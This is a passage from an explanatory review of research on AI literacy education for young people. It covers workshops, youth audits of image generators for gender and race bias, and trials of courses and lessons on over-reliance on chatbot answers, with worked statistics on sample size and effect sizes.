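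A longer programme gives participants time to work with AI as well as imagine it. *What If AI Carried Her Imagination?* (Li, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes seven weekends in which Black girls aged 10 to 12 wrote stories with generative AI. The programme drew on Afrofuturism, a movement in art and fiction that imagines the future through Black history and culture. The girls developed characters and plots and presented their stories in groups. The researchers report that the girls learned to write prompts, criticise bias and consider privacy.

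### A breathing sensor and twelve cards

In *There Are a LOT of Moral Issues with Biowearables*, Antle, Murai and colleagues (2022) tried critical making with 11 Canadian children aged 12 to 14. Biowearables are wearable devices that track bodily processes such as breathing. Each child joined one of two online workshops from home during the pandemic, for ten hours over two weeks. They received a small programmable computer, a breathing sensor, lights and a pinwheel by post, and decided how the lights and pinwheel should respond to their breath.

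They also received 12 ethics cards covering six issues. Each issue had one card with an explanation and one with questions. For example, "authority" is about where people get information about themselves, and one of its questions is what the wearer can learn about her feelings from breathing data. As in the Danish card-based workshop, the cards were for use during the design work.

Murai and colleagues searched the videos, chat messages, design journals and observers' notes for moments of reflection. They concluded that the approach was feasible, and they describe five of the children in detail, under invented names. Vida, aged 13, said that a watch that tells you to take more steps is "making a choice for you". Kiana, also 13, who had never programmed before, noticed that people can cheat a step counter by sitting down and swinging their arms. She later found her first prototype too distracting,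 and used the card on "authenticity" to explain why she had chosen a simpler one.

Jamie, another 13-year-old, realised that constant feedback would make her angry, because she would have to think about every breath. She added a way to turn off the display, which dealt with the annoyance, but the device kept tracking and collecting data.

For Amelia, aged 14, the practical work of making got in the way of critical reflection, and the researchers found little evidence that she had engaged in it. She had connection problems, missed a session and had no time to work on the kit between school and the workshop. During the final presentation she became visibly upset, and a facilitator took her into a private video room to talk. In a classroom, someone would probably have noticed sooner that she was falling behind.

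### An ethical matrix for a video recommender

Pupils can also organise their criticism in an ethical matrix, a table that sets the people whom a technology affects against the values at stake. The British bioethicist Ben Mepham devised it in the 1990s to assess new food and farming technologies. Daniella DiPaola, Blakeley Payne and Cynthia Breazeal took up this way of thinking about stakeholders and values in *Decoding design agendas* (2020), an ethical design activity for middle-school pupils. A small matrix for a system that recommends videos might look like this:

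| Who is affected | Well-being | Freedom to choose | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 12-year-old viewer | Enjoys the videos and still gets enough sleep | Can turn recommendations off | Gets good recommendations in her own language |
| A person who makes videos | Earns a steady income | Can try a new subject without losing her audience | Has a chance against bigger channels |
| A boy whom a video mocks | Doesn't face harassment at school | Can get the video taken down | Gets the same protection as a celebrity |
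| The company | Earns enough to keep going | Can change its own product | Follows the same rules as its competitors |

Each cell states what one party could reasonably want. Pupils then check a possible change against each cell. If the company stops playing the next video automatically, the viewer makes more of her own choices and may sleep better. The cruel video may reach fewer people, but the video maker and the company probably lose income.

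That makes three gains and two losses, but pupils shouldn't decide by counting. If they add rows for an advertiser and a record label, which also lose income, there are three gains and four losses, though the change is the same. They have to argue about how much each gain and loss matters. A boy's safety at school may outweigh several small losses of income.

The choice of rows and columns matters too. A class that leaves out the mocked boy, who may never use the service, will miss one of the worst harms. A teacher who supplies all the values in advance does part of the pupils' thinking for them. In the collection by Sharma and colleagues, Veldhuis, Kenny and Antle say it is still unclear whether pupils reflect best on values they find themselves, values adults give them, or values they draw at random and have to defend.

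### What went wrong in the workshops

In Veldhuis and her co-authors' speculative workshops, pupils held on to efficiency and the economy they knew, as well as to feasible ideas. The designs that Sharma, Howell and colleagues collected suggest the same. When facilitators asked them to imagine the future, the children came up with nannies, housework robots and a bank. A group of Finnish boys designed the bank, which would give every child the same starting sum and take money away from anyone who used it badly.

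*Expansive Participatory AI* (2022) describes a workshop that took young people out of school to everyday places, including a house that 70 students shared. They used junk to build ideal spaces for working together, and only then considered what technology could add. The organisers found that this helped them rethink what schools are for. The unusual setting may have helped, and running the same exercise in a classroom would show how much.

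However, thinking about feasibility can also help young people criticise AI. The child's practical question about who could afford the brain chips was one of the sharpest criticisms in any of the four workshops.

Even participants who were good at tracing AI's effects from individuals to society found power a harder subject. One group in Finland said that nobody could hack its robot because NASA had supplied the security. Sharma, Howell and colleagues suggest that children may question how a technology works before they question large institutions.

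Pupils can easily drop a value while they are making something. For example, a group might want its homework chatbot to be honest about what it doesn't know, but remove the constant "I'm not sure" because classmates find it irritating. That may be a reasonable compromise, but nothing in the finished chatbot would show that the pupils had made one. A log of such decisions would let the class discuss them. Veldhuis and her co-authors found written reflection and checks by classmates essential for keeping criticism going, and say that values often became vague once such support was reduced.

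Kenny and colleagues see potential for transformative agency in speculative workshops, but nobody yet knows whether imagining alternatives leads young people to act. After the anti-bullying workshop, one child said you should help someone who is being bullied, but doing that in a playground is harder than saying it in a discussion. Researchers would have to return months later to find out what pupils did.

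The teenagers whom Lee and colleagues studied, some of whom reworked Spotify's danceability score, went beyond discussion. They worked at YR Media, an American network of young journalists and artists, and published interactive stories about AI for a wide audience. In another project, they investigated facial recognition and surveillance. Like the Norwegian metalworkers, they had the support of an organisation, in their case a newsroom, which few school classes have.

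### How much of the criticism comes from adults?

In all these workshops, the adults who asked the questions and analysed the answers wanted young people to criticise technology. Sharma, Howell and colleagues say they weren't surprised to find ethical concerns, because they had prompted the children to discuss them. They had asked about fairness, "bad things" that could happen and what to do if the technology made a mistake. Harm, mistakes and responsibility then became themes in the findings. The remark about the price of brain chips is stronger evidence of independent thought, because it was one child's objection to another group's idea.

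Adults outnumbered the children in the Canadian workshops. Each workshop had six researchers and one staff member from a partner organisation for five or six children, though only one or two facilitators spoke to the children at a time. The published conversations show how much the facilitators contributed. When Jamie was designing a device that lit up if a sleeper stopped breathing, a facilitator raised an objection, asking whether the light would wake the sleeper and suggesting that the pinwheel might too, which could be annoying. Jamie, who wanted the sleeper to wake up, sensibly replied that people could use the device for a few nights to find out whether they had a problem.

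The adults may have missed a good point Vida made because they were listening for a harm. Two facilitators asked her about the effects of her breathing device and how it dealt with the issue of authority. Murai and colleagues conclude that she couldn't identify any unintended consequences, but she had said that, with practice, people would remember the breathing exercises when they didn't have the device. She had complained that the watch made people depend on it, so a device that teaches its users to do without it is a fair response. The two facilitators and the main observer also analysed the data, so nobody from outside the team checked such judgements.

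Adults also influence a workshop before it begins. *Reimagining AI* (2024), which explores speculative workshops for Black, Indigenous and other young people of colour, starts from the view that biased algorithms can worsen existing injustices. Good evidence supports this view, but participants who express it afterwards may have picked it up from the organisers. In Lancaster University's project in Lancashire schools, teachers choose the critical scenarios and children then respond to them. At YR Media, some of the researchers helped teach the participants and edit the work that they then studied.

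The prompts are still useful teaching, since pupils seldom reflect critically without them. Simon Fraser University's *Critical Data-driven AI Literacy* describes such help as "scaffolding", which teachers can gradually remove as pupils become more independent. A maths teacher who gives hints later sets a test without them, but these workshops did not test whether pupils could reflect critically without prompts.

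Researchers could test, with few extra resources, whether these workshops teach pupils to criticise technology for themselves. They could ask half of the groups what might go wrong with their designs and the other half how people would use them. Someone who doesn't know which question each group got could then count the criticisms. A few weeks later, researchers could show each pupil an unfamiliar device, without cards or a facilitator, and ask whether their school should buy it. They could also have a facilitator make a bad criticism on purpose, for example that the breathing sensor can read people's thoughts, and see how many pupils disagree.

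## Studies in which teenagers test AI systems for bias

An algorithm audit is a systematic test of a system's outputs from outside. It can help pupils settle whether an image generator favours men, for example. Auditors put many inputs into a working system, count the different kinds of output and compare the counts. Anyone who doubts their conclusion can check the same outputs.

Most of the research on teenage auditors comes from two American groups, the University of Pennsylvania team behind the babyGPTs and a group that works with Jaemarie Solyst, now at the University of Washington. Their studies were small and took place outside school.

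### How an audit works

*Learning About Algorithm Auditing in Five Steps* (Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues, 2024) divides an audit into five steps and illustrates them with a 2021 study of Google's image search led by Danaé Metaxa, who also works on the Pennsylvania studies.

1. **Form a hypothesis.** Metaxa's team expected image searches for common jobs to show gender and racial bias.
2. **Design the inputs.** They listed 100 occupations, including some with an even mix of workers and some without.
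3. **Run the test.** For each occupation, a program saved the first 100 pictures.
4. **Compare the outputs.** Online workers recorded the apparent gender and race of the people in the pictures. The team then compared the totals with official figures for the American workforce, and found too many men and too many White people.
5. **Report the results.** Auditors can write for the company, for lawmakers or for the public.

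The second step separates an audit from a complaint about one strange result. Auditors who choose their inputs as they go tend to collect examples that fit what they already believe.

Auditors can test a system without seeing its code, because they control the inputs and can see the outputs. Researchers have long tested landlords and employers in a similar way, by sending applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney ran more than 2,000 Google searches for people's names and found that names more common among Black Americans more often brought up advertisements suggesting the person had an arrest record.

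An audit from outside can't easily show what causes a bias, because lopsided training data, a hidden instruction and a badly designed safety filter might each produce the same pattern.

### Why ten pictures aren't enough

Suppose a pupil thinks that an image generator shows pilots as men. She asks it for "a pilot at work" ten times and gets eight men. That looks like proof, but a generator that was equally likely to show a man or a woman would produce eight or more of the same gender about 11% of the time:

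2 × (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 11%

Ten pictures can come out in 1,024 equally likely sequences of men and women. Of these, 45 have exactly eight men, ten have nine and one has ten. Another 56 have eight or more women, which makes 112 in total.

With 50 pictures, the same proportion would be 40 or more of one gender. A generator equally likely to show either gender would produce that result in only about one in 42,000 sets of 50.

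Small samples cause even more trouble when a whole class uses them. If 28 pupils each test a different job with ten pictures, about three of them can expect a result this lopsided even from an unbiased generator. If only those three present their findings, the class will believe in three biases that don't exist.

Now suppose the class asks for 50 pilots and gets 40 men. Chance is no longer a good explanation, but the pupils still don't know whether the word "pilot" made the difference. They need a comparison prompt, which changes only the thing they want to test:

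| Prompt | Men in 50 pictures, generator A | Men in 50 pictures, generator B |
|---|---|---|
| "a pilot at work" | 40 | 40 |
| "a person at work" | 26 | 39 |

Generator A shows pilots differently from people in general. Generator B shows mostly men for both, so correcting only how it shows pilots would leave the main fault in place. A class that tested only pilots couldn't tell the two generators apart.

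The pupils also have to decide what a fair result would be, because counting alone can't settle that. Well over 90% of airline pilots are men, so a generator whose pictures of pilots show 80% men shows a higher share of women than the real workforce has. Metaxa's team used the real workforce as its standard. A class might prefer equal numbers, on the grounds that children get ideas about their future from such pictures.

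### Auditing one another's projects

In *Youth as Peer Auditors* (Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues, 2024), 13 teenagers aged 14 and 15 spent two weeks building classifiers and testing each other's. The designers of each project wrote a factsheet on what it was supposed to do, then gave it to their peers to audit. Auditors rotated every five minutes so that people with different ideas tested each project. They logged every test and wrote a report for the designers.

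The auditors found that a glove for recognising basketball moves kept failing for people six feet or taller. A fighting game worked well only in front of a plain white wall with one player in view. Designers can easily miss such faults if they test a project on themselves in the room where they built it.

The researchers interviewed the teenagers before and after the workshop, and had them examine classifiers with deliberate faults. The rabbits in one classifier's training data were all white. In another's, hands appeared only in pictures of pencils, so it labeled a marker in someone's hand a pencil. All 13 teenagers spotted biases in the second interview, compared with 11 in the first. Each teenager named an average of 12.8 possible problems with data or design in the second interview, up from 6.9 in the first.

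The second figure is more interesting, since nearly everyone could spot bias from the start. But the researchers didn't check whether the problems the teenagers named were real. The two interviews also seem to have used different classifiers, as the examples quoted in the paper involve pets in the first interview and pencils in the second. The number of teenagers who noticed bias connected with a picture's setting rose from five to 12, and the pencil classifier had that kind of fault, so some of the improvement may come from the change of classifier.

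The Pennsylvania team found that teenagers who audited without much structure drew hasty conclusions from a few tests, so it taught the five steps in its next workshops. *Learning About Algorithm Auditing in Five Steps* follows one pair, Ishmael and Ziyi (pseudonyms), as they audit a TikTok filter their classmates had designed to give people red hair and red clothes. The pair noticed that the filter also seemed to turn everyone into a woman. To test this, they collected 33 photographs and arranged them on a chart by gender and hair length, adding non-binary people after an educator asked about them.

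Every output looked female. The 33 pictures were enough to show the effect because it was so strong and each output could be compared with its original photograph. The pair made a mistake in their percentages, though, recording their photographs as 60% male, 30% female and 30% non-binary, which adds up to 120%. The researchers had chosen this pair as the most promising of the three teams they recorded, so other teams may have done worse.

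### A full audit of TikTok's image model

*Learning AI Auditing* (Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues, November 2025) describes a much larger audit later in the same workshop. Fourteen teenagers aged 14 and 15 tested the image model in Effect House, TikTok's tool for designing filters. The model changes a photograph according to a written prompt.

The idea came from a boy whom the paper calls Kayden. When he typed "basketball player", the model made the people in several different photographs Black with beards. When he typed "tennis player", it made a woman White. The lead researcher combined this with other pupils' ideas into one hypothesis, that the model reinforces gender and race stereotypes about occupations. The teenagers chose 25 occupations, including nail technician and rapper, which the researchers had not seen in any expert audit. They put each occupation into four prompts, such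 as "a happy carpenter", and tried every prompt on 12 photographs that the researchers supplied, for a total of 1,200 tests.

In small groups, the teenagers analysed 13 of the occupations. The researchers later labelled all 1,200 pictures themselves and compared the results:

| Occupation | Teenagers' result | Researchers' result |
|---|---|---|
| Rapper | 96% more masculine | 96% masculine |
| Carpenter | 91.7% men | 94% masculine |
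| Fast-food worker | 80% feminine | 75% feminine |
| Priest | 100% men | 83% masculine |

Morales-Navarro and colleagues conclude that the two analyses had similar results and found bias in the same direction. That is mostly true, but one pair reported that every judge looked female. The researchers found the highest share of female-looking outputs for receptionists, at 83%. By their count, two of the 12 people, including the actor Jason Momoa, looked masculine in every output, so no occupation could have reached 100%. The pair may have looked at only some of the judges or used a looser definition.

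The adults also had trouble with definitions. When three researchers labelled the same pictures for changes in skin complexion, they agreed only half the time and had to drop the category. Ziyi had already argued that her group should count wrinkles and grey hair instead of people who looked "older", because it was hard to say what "older" meant. The researchers used the same two signs.

Five of the six groups of teenagers also commented on age, which wasn't in their hypothesis and which audits of image systems rarely examine. The researchers confirmed that wrinkles or grey hair appeared or disappeared in 47% of the pictures, while a person's apparent race changed in 13%. Presidents and senators looked older, for example. An auditor who notices a pattern partway through should normally test it on new pictures, since any large set contains some patterns by chance. A neutral prompt such as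 "a person at work" would also have helped, because the model might add wrinkles to almost anybody.

Yasmin Kafai, one of the researchers, tells teachers in an article for Penn GSE that they can keep datasets small, because experts who did the same analysis at scale came to the same conclusions as students. The TikTok study doesn't support that advice. The experts analysed the teenagers' own 1,200 pictures, which included 48 for each occupation, so the comparison shows that teenagers can label pictures sensibly, but not that ten pictures would have been enough. The 48 pictures also provide less evidence than 48 independent tests would, because they all came from the same 12 faces.

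### Looking for bias in everyday tools

*Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (Solyst, Peng and colleagues, 2025) examined what teenagers could find in two hours, whereas a full audit takes days. The researchers asked 17 teenagers, aged 13 to 17, to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and the suggestions in its search bar. The teenagers drew on subjects they knew well. A girl who loved sharks spotted that the generator had drawn the wrong species, and one who crocheted saw that the stitches in its image were impossible.

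The teenagers then had a 15-minute lesson on bias and tried again. The share of their prompts about race, gender, jobs or other aspects of identity rose from 11% to 48%. Solyst and colleagues take this as evidence that the teenagers understood AI's effects on society more deeply. But the lesson's examples were all about identity, so the teenagers may have looked for what the adults had just shown them. Checks of plain facts fell from 17% of prompts to 5%, and the researchers acknowledge that such help can narrow what young people look for.

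Finally, the teenagers used a prototype tool that displayed the results of two prompts side by side. One girl compared "soccer player" with "ballet dancer" and got mostly men for the first and mostly women for the second. A boy tried "genius person" and "dumb person", and both prompts produced mainly White men. He decided that the real problem was that the generator produced images for "dumb person" at all.

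The researchers agreed with the teenagers that there was harm in 19 of 20 reports, but they were judging the results on display and didn't test whether the pattern would continue over 50 pictures. The need for repetition is clearest in an example from the week before the 2024 American presidential election. A participant asked the generator for a "future president" and gasped when it produced one of the candidates. The paper calls this a strong bias, but any picture of a future president has to show somebody, so a single picture isn't enough to establish a bias.

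Young people can also run into bias while making something. In *Grillz on a hijabi* (Solyst, Fong and colleagues, 2025), five Black Muslim girls aged 14 to 18 spent three days designing fashion collections, mostly with ChatGPT. The models in the pictures were nearly always light-skinned and thin unless the girls asked for something else. The system drew hijabs with a fringe showing, and produced a man every time one girl used "Khaleeji", an Arabic word for anyone from the Gulf. An auditor who didn't know these customs could have missed the mistakes.

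One of the girls changed her prompt for a red gothic dress a word or two at a time. She added "modest", then "poc" (person of colour), then replaced "poc" with "hijab". This is close to using comparison prompts, but she wanted a good picture and stopped when she got one. The girls' observations would make good hypotheses for an audit, but by themselves they don't show how often the faults occur.

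### What auditing adds to building

Pupils who audit an AI system have to work backwards from its results, as they would with any commercial system, whereas pupils who build a classifier know where its data came from. Auditing belongs to the "decoding" side of computational empowerment, and it lets pupils use evidence instead of guessing what the designers intended. It also gives them a reason to calculate accuracy for each group, which builders may not think to do until someone complains.

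Testing AI systems can also teach teenagers to accept an unwelcome result. In the peer-audit interviews, a girl called Fatimah expected an image generator to show a Black man for "thug", but it produced a White man who looked like the rapper Eminem. One picture proves little either way, but she reported it even though it contradicted her prediction.

Building models is better than testing them for learning what causes bias. When Solyst and colleagues asked the fashion designers why the models were so often White, one blamed people who gather data without noticing their own bias, and another suggested that the developers had been "in a rush and lazy". Both explanations are possible, but neither girl could check hers. Someone who has retrained a model with better data has at least seen one explanation confirmed.

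No study has measured the effects of building and auditing separately. The teenagers in *Youth as Peer Auditors* did both, and there was no comparison group. The researchers suggest comparing a group that only builds, a group that only audits and a group that does both. The best evidence so far that the activities support each other is that seven of the 13 teenagers said auditing other people's projects had helped them see their own differently.

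### Does anyone act on what they find?

Designers listened when their classmates audited their work. One girl said the auditors had told her to add more variety to a category, which she could do herself. It is less clear whether companies would listen. In the TikTok study, Ziyi and another teenager, Kalem, wrote a video script for the developers of Effect House. The groups showed their reports to each other on the last day, but the paper doesn't mention whether anyone sent the results to TikTok, or any reply from the company. Solyst's participants wrote their reports in a prototype. Most of them thought such reports should go to the companies that make AI, though one predicted that companies wouldn't deal with them because "they just want money".

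Adults have sometimes had more success in getting companies to change their systems. In 2020, a Twitter user noticed that the site's cropping tool had cut a darker-skinned person out of a picture's preview, and others then tested the tool in public. Twitter did its own study of the tool and largely stopped using it the following year. Unlike a report that stays in a workshop, the complaint had a large audience and a company willing to investigate it.

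For their final project, three Czech secondary-school students worked with a Slovak research institute to audit the videos that Instagram recommends to teenagers. Pytlík, Macák and Tvaroh report in *How Students Help (Us) Audit Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that harmful videos made up 3% of the feed on phones that had been used to search for such material, and none of the feed on the others. The audit used only four phones, so these figures are a first indication at most. The project earned the students top marks, second place in two national competitions and a university scholarship. The paper doesn't mention any response from Instagram.

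Schools have responded mainly by teaching more auditing. In *You Can Actually Do Something*, Noh, Fields and colleagues (2026) studied five experienced computer science teachers who spent a year developing audit lessons with researchers. Teenagers also helped develop the lessons, as Noh, Fields and colleagues describe in *Youth as Advisors in Participatory Design* (2025). The resulting lessons are free, and Penn GSE says they require no coding experience.

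None of these studies had pupils audit software that their own school uses on them, such as a program that marks essays or flags suspected cheating. That would be a good next step because a school can demand an explanation from its supplier or cancel the contract, and the pupils could see whether it does.

### Offensive output and changing systems

Teenagers who look for bias see insulting pictures and text, sometimes about themselves. In their written reports, Solyst's participants most often expressed surprise and disgust. They had laughed and talked while trying to break the systems together, but using the comparison tool was more solitary and less fun. A girl who tests how a generator portrays people like her may learn a lot, but a teacher shouldn't make her do it for the benefit of the class.

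Teachers can reduce the risk by using outputs that somebody has already checked. CRAFT's *How can I audit the algorithms behind everyday social media filters?* offers a lesson with a ready-made database of inputs and outputs from TikTok's manga filter. Kafai suggests that teachers of younger pupils plant biases in a small dataset for the pupils to find. With either approach, pupils can still practise counting and comparing, but they can't test their own hunches the way Kayden did with his basketball player.

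Saved outputs are also practical because AI systems keep changing. Kafai warns that the results of a live audit will probably differ from year to year. The Czech students had to keep updating their software as social media apps changed their layout and code. Results can also depend on settings. When one of the TikTok auditors turned up the prompt strength, he saw gender changes that hadn't appeared before.

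A class that wants to repeat an audit should save every output, the date, the exact prompt, the settings and the version of the system. Suppose that last year's class got 40 men in 50 pictures of pilots. If this year's class gets 36, the difference could easily be due to chance, but if it gets 26, the system has probably changed. The company may have dealt with the stereotype in general or corrected only the pictures of pilots. To find out, the class would have to test some jobs that last year's report didn't mention.

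## Measured courses and trials: what pupils learn

When a class audits an image generator, it counts the system's mistakes, but finding out what the pupils have learned requires testing them too, preferably before and after the lessons and alongside similar pupils who had none. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have evaluated several courses that teach technique and ethics together, one of them against a comparison group. Shorter trials in Estonia and France came closer to measuring overtrust, because pupils had to decide what to do with a chatbot's help.

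### The MIT courses

Blakeley Payne's 2019 curriculum for American middle schools was the first in the series. Payne built the ethics of AI into the technical lessons, whereas university courses had mostly left it to the final weeks or to a separate class. In one lesson, pupils write instructions for the best peanut butter and jelly sandwich, then find that "best" can mean tastiest, healthiest or quickest to make. Later they redesign YouTube's recommendations using an ethical matrix. *AI + Ethics Curricula for Middle School Youth* (Williams, Ali and colleagues, 2022) reports that pupils often named money and popularity as the aims behind YouTube's system.

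Williams and her colleagues built on Payne's approach in three new courses, which they taught online with 11 schoolteachers in the summer of 2020. The 78 pupils were about 12 years old on average, and six of them took two courses. Each course lasted a week, with two to two and a half hours of lessons a day.

| Course | Pupils | Technique | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Creative AI* | 38 | How AI generates pictures and text | Benefits and harms of generated media, including deepfakes |
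| *Dancing with AI* | 21 | Training classifiers on images and body poses | Finding flaws in training data, and who might suffer from them |
| *How to Train Your Robot* | 25 | Classifiers that control a small robot | Redesigning a voice assistant for classrooms |

Pupils did best on questions about biased data. One question described a program that recognises red apples but rejects green and yellow ones. All 18 pupils who answered chose the right explanation, that its training data included only red apples. Seventeen of 18 also worked out why a system might label men as doctors and women as nurses.

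These scores are weaker evidence of learning than they seem. The questions were multiple-choice, pupils hadn't answered them before the course, and the instructors had just explained a very similar case about white and pink marshmallows. Pupils found it harder to say what to do about the bias. Twelve of 17 suggested an acceptable fix for the apple program, while four just asked for more data without saying what kind, even though more pictures of red apples wouldn't help.

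One pupil's project shows that a lesson on bias can fail to carry over to the pupil's own work. The pupil built a classifier to tell which foods are safe for dogs, and gave it 27 examples of safe foods but only 14 of unsafe ones. It tended to call foods safe, and calling an unsafe food safe is the more dangerous mistake.

In *Creative AI*, pupils took the same quiz on spotting deepfakes before and after learning some techniques for doing so. The average score was 53.4 before the lesson and 53.6 after. A 10-year-old explained that there were too many tiny details to look at. So pupils can learn how AI makes fake pictures and what harm these do without getting better at recognising them. The quiz result is probably the most useful in the study, because many people assume such lessons teach pupils to spot fakes.

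Many of the other results come from very small groups. For example, 17 pupils answered a question about how an image generator learns, and the number who got it right rose from 7 to 12. Teachers had picked the pupils, so they may have been unusually keen. There was no comparison group, and the researchers say their tests need more checking, including on pupils who haven't taken a course.

### DAILy, with and without a comparison group

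DAILy, short for "Developing AI Literacy", is a longer MIT course of 22 lessons and about 30 hours. Pupils first consider which everyday technologies use AI. They then build a decision tree to sort pasta shapes, train a face detector and act out the workings of a neural network. They look for bias in their own models, test whether more data reduces it, and choose new examples to correct it. The last technical topic is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network makes pictures and another classifies them as real or fake. Other lessons cover how AI may change the jobs pupils are interested in.

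The first pupils to take DAILy, online in 2020, were 10 to 14 years old, and 87% came from groups under-represented in science and computing. Lee, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Developing Middle School Students’ AI Literacy*, reported significant gains in the pupils' understanding of AI, knowledge of bias and readiness to adapt to jobs that involve AI. But the course's designers also taught it. According to Popular Science, MIT repeated the course in 2021 at a summer camp that included middle-school teachers, so they could take it back to their schools.

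Two technology teachers then taught DAILy in their own classrooms. *An Effectiveness Study of Teacher-Led AI Literacy Curriculum in K-12 Classrooms* (Zhang, Lee and Moore, 2024) compared 89 of the teachers' pupils with 69 they had taught the year before, who had no lessons on AI. Both groups took a multiple-choice test of AI concepts twice. They started at the same level, but on the second test the DAILy pupils averaged 64% and the others 56%.

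To compare results from different tests, researchers often convert them into an effect size called Cohen's d:

d = (difference between two averages) ÷ (typical spread of the scores)

The spread here is the standard deviation, about 14 percentage points across the two groups, so the 8-point difference between the groups at the end was roughly 0.6 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average DAILy pupil did better than about 72% of the comparison group. Zhang and her colleagues instead give a d for each group's own improvement, 0.88 for the DAILy pupils and 0.28 for the others. The 0.88 doesn't measure the effect of the course alone, because pupils who never took the course improved too.

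An effect of 0.6 is large for a school course, though it amounts to a difference of between one and two questions on a 20-question test after 30 hours of lessons. An effect size measures how far a group has moved relative to the differences between pupils, but not whether the pupils now know enough.

The two groups also took their tests in different school years, which weakens the comparison. The comparison pupils took theirs in 2021–22, and the DAILy pupils took theirs in 2022–23. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the DAILy pupils heard far more about AI outside the course. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference in results, because the DAILy pupils did no better on the questions about general types of machine learning, where everyday exposure should have helped most.

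The test also favours the course. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* points out that the test's designers based the questions on DAILy. Some of the questions are about GANs, which few 12-year-olds would come across otherwise. A test that follows the lessons closely is a fair way to check whether pupils learned them, but it can exaggerate how much they learned about AI in general. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) reports a similar result from a small American study of adult trainees, whose scores rose clearly on quizzes after each unit but not on two broader tests of AI literacy. Other methods of generating images have also largely replaced GANs, so the questions about GANs are now out of date.

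One of the two teachers taught DAILy every day for two and a half months, and his pupils averaged 68% at the end. The other taught it once a week for five months, and her pupils averaged 61%. She said they kept forgetting the previous week's lesson. Daily lessons may well work better, but each timetable had only one teacher, so the difference could equally come from the teachers.

Pupils' interest in AI fell slightly during the course, from 3.45 to 3.31 on a five-point scale, though this could be due to chance. The teacher who taught the course weekly said that many of her pupils felt offended when they learned that AI tools were biased. Zhang and her colleagues report that the teachers suggested adding more examples of AI's benefits. That might keep pupils interested, but lower enthusiasm isn't necessarily a sign of bad teaching if it comes from learning something true about AI.

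### Distrust or discernment?

A pupil can understand GANs and biased data and still believe a chatbot's wrong answer. To test for this, a researcher has to show pupils some chatbot answers and see which ones they accept.

Suppose a pupil sees 20 answers from a chatbot, ten right and ten wrong. At first she accepts nine of the right answers and eight of the wrong ones. She then takes one of two lessons:

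| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good decisions out of 20 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 11 | 0.44 |
| After lesson A | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 11 | 0.25 |
| After lesson B | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 16 | 1.81 |

A good decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. After lesson A, the pupil accepts half as many wrong answers but rejects four more right ones, so she makes no more good decisions than before. She has become more suspicious of all answers, which would look like success if we counted only the wrong answers she accepts. After lesson B, she accepts as many right answers as before and far fewer wrong ones, so she has got better at telling them apart.

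The last column comes from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed to study tasks such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen. It separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from her general tendency to say yes:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. A pupil who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0, whether she accepts nearly everything or nearly nothing. The small drop after lesson A means little, because with so few answers a single decision can cause it.

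Lesson A would look worse with a chatbot that is usually right. If 90 out of 100 answers were right and the pupil still accepted the same share of right answers and the same share of wrong ones, she would make 83 good decisions before any lesson, 51 after lesson A and 88 after lesson B.

Researchers call accepting wrong advice "over-reliance" and rejecting right advice "under-reliance". *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that under-reliance has been studied much less, though it can do as much harm.

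### An Estonian trial that resembles lesson A

Few researchers have compared pupils who had lessons on AI with pupils who hadn't. Besides the DAILy study, two such trials are easy to find, and only one assigned pupils at random. It is also the closest to the invented test. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian pupils aged 18 and 19 one of two texts about ChatGPT. One group spent about four minutes reading an explanation of how ChatGPT works, examples of its mistakes and advice on using it. The other group read only a short introduction.

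All the pupils then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, four of which were wrong. Pupils who had read the whole text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, and those who had read only the introduction accepted 56%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pupils who had read the whole text also accepted fewer of the right answers, 63% compared with 81%, and this difference was statistically significant (d = 0.78). The gap between right and wrong answers accepted was about 14 percentage points for the whole text and 25 for the introduction alone.

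So the text produced something like lesson A. With 36 pupils, though, the trial may have been too small to detect a useful reduction in over-reliance. Puppart and Aru excluded five pupils who read the longer text in under 30 seconds but set no minimum reading time for the short one, which may have removed the most careless pupils from only one group.

Another problem with distrust is that knowing ChatGPT was wrong did most pupils little good, because they couldn't solve the puzzle themselves. The detailed results show that pupils rejected a wrong answer 69 times and then had to pick their own from four options. They got it right 22 times, when blind guessing would have produced about 17. A maths lesson might help pupils who can't solve the puzzle, but a lesson on AI can't make up for that gap.

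Experiments outside schools also suggest that general caution isn't enough. In an image classification study by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, people received advice from an AI system that got worse over time. TRR 318, the German research centre behind the study, reports that urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on health information, messages about risk lowered trust in language models (d = −0.45) but did not make people more confident about when to rely on them. People who knew more about AI did become more confident. These results fit the earlier evidence that warnings can cause general distrust.

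### A French workshop with practice

The French trial gave pupils more time and a chance to practise. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a middle school. The pupils learned how language models produce text and why they make mistakes. In small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and improved the prompt. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils who hadn't attended used a chatbot to work on six science problems.

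Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half the prompts left out something important. For instance, pupils might have to explain why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same room, and an incomplete prompt might not mention that the spoons were in the same room. The pupils didn't know that some prompts were faulty. They could use the suggested prompt or write their own, and ask further questions, before writing an answer in their own words.

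| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used a complete prompt | 74% | 79% |
| Used an incomplete prompt | 52% | 67% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59% | 28% |
| Average mark for the final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

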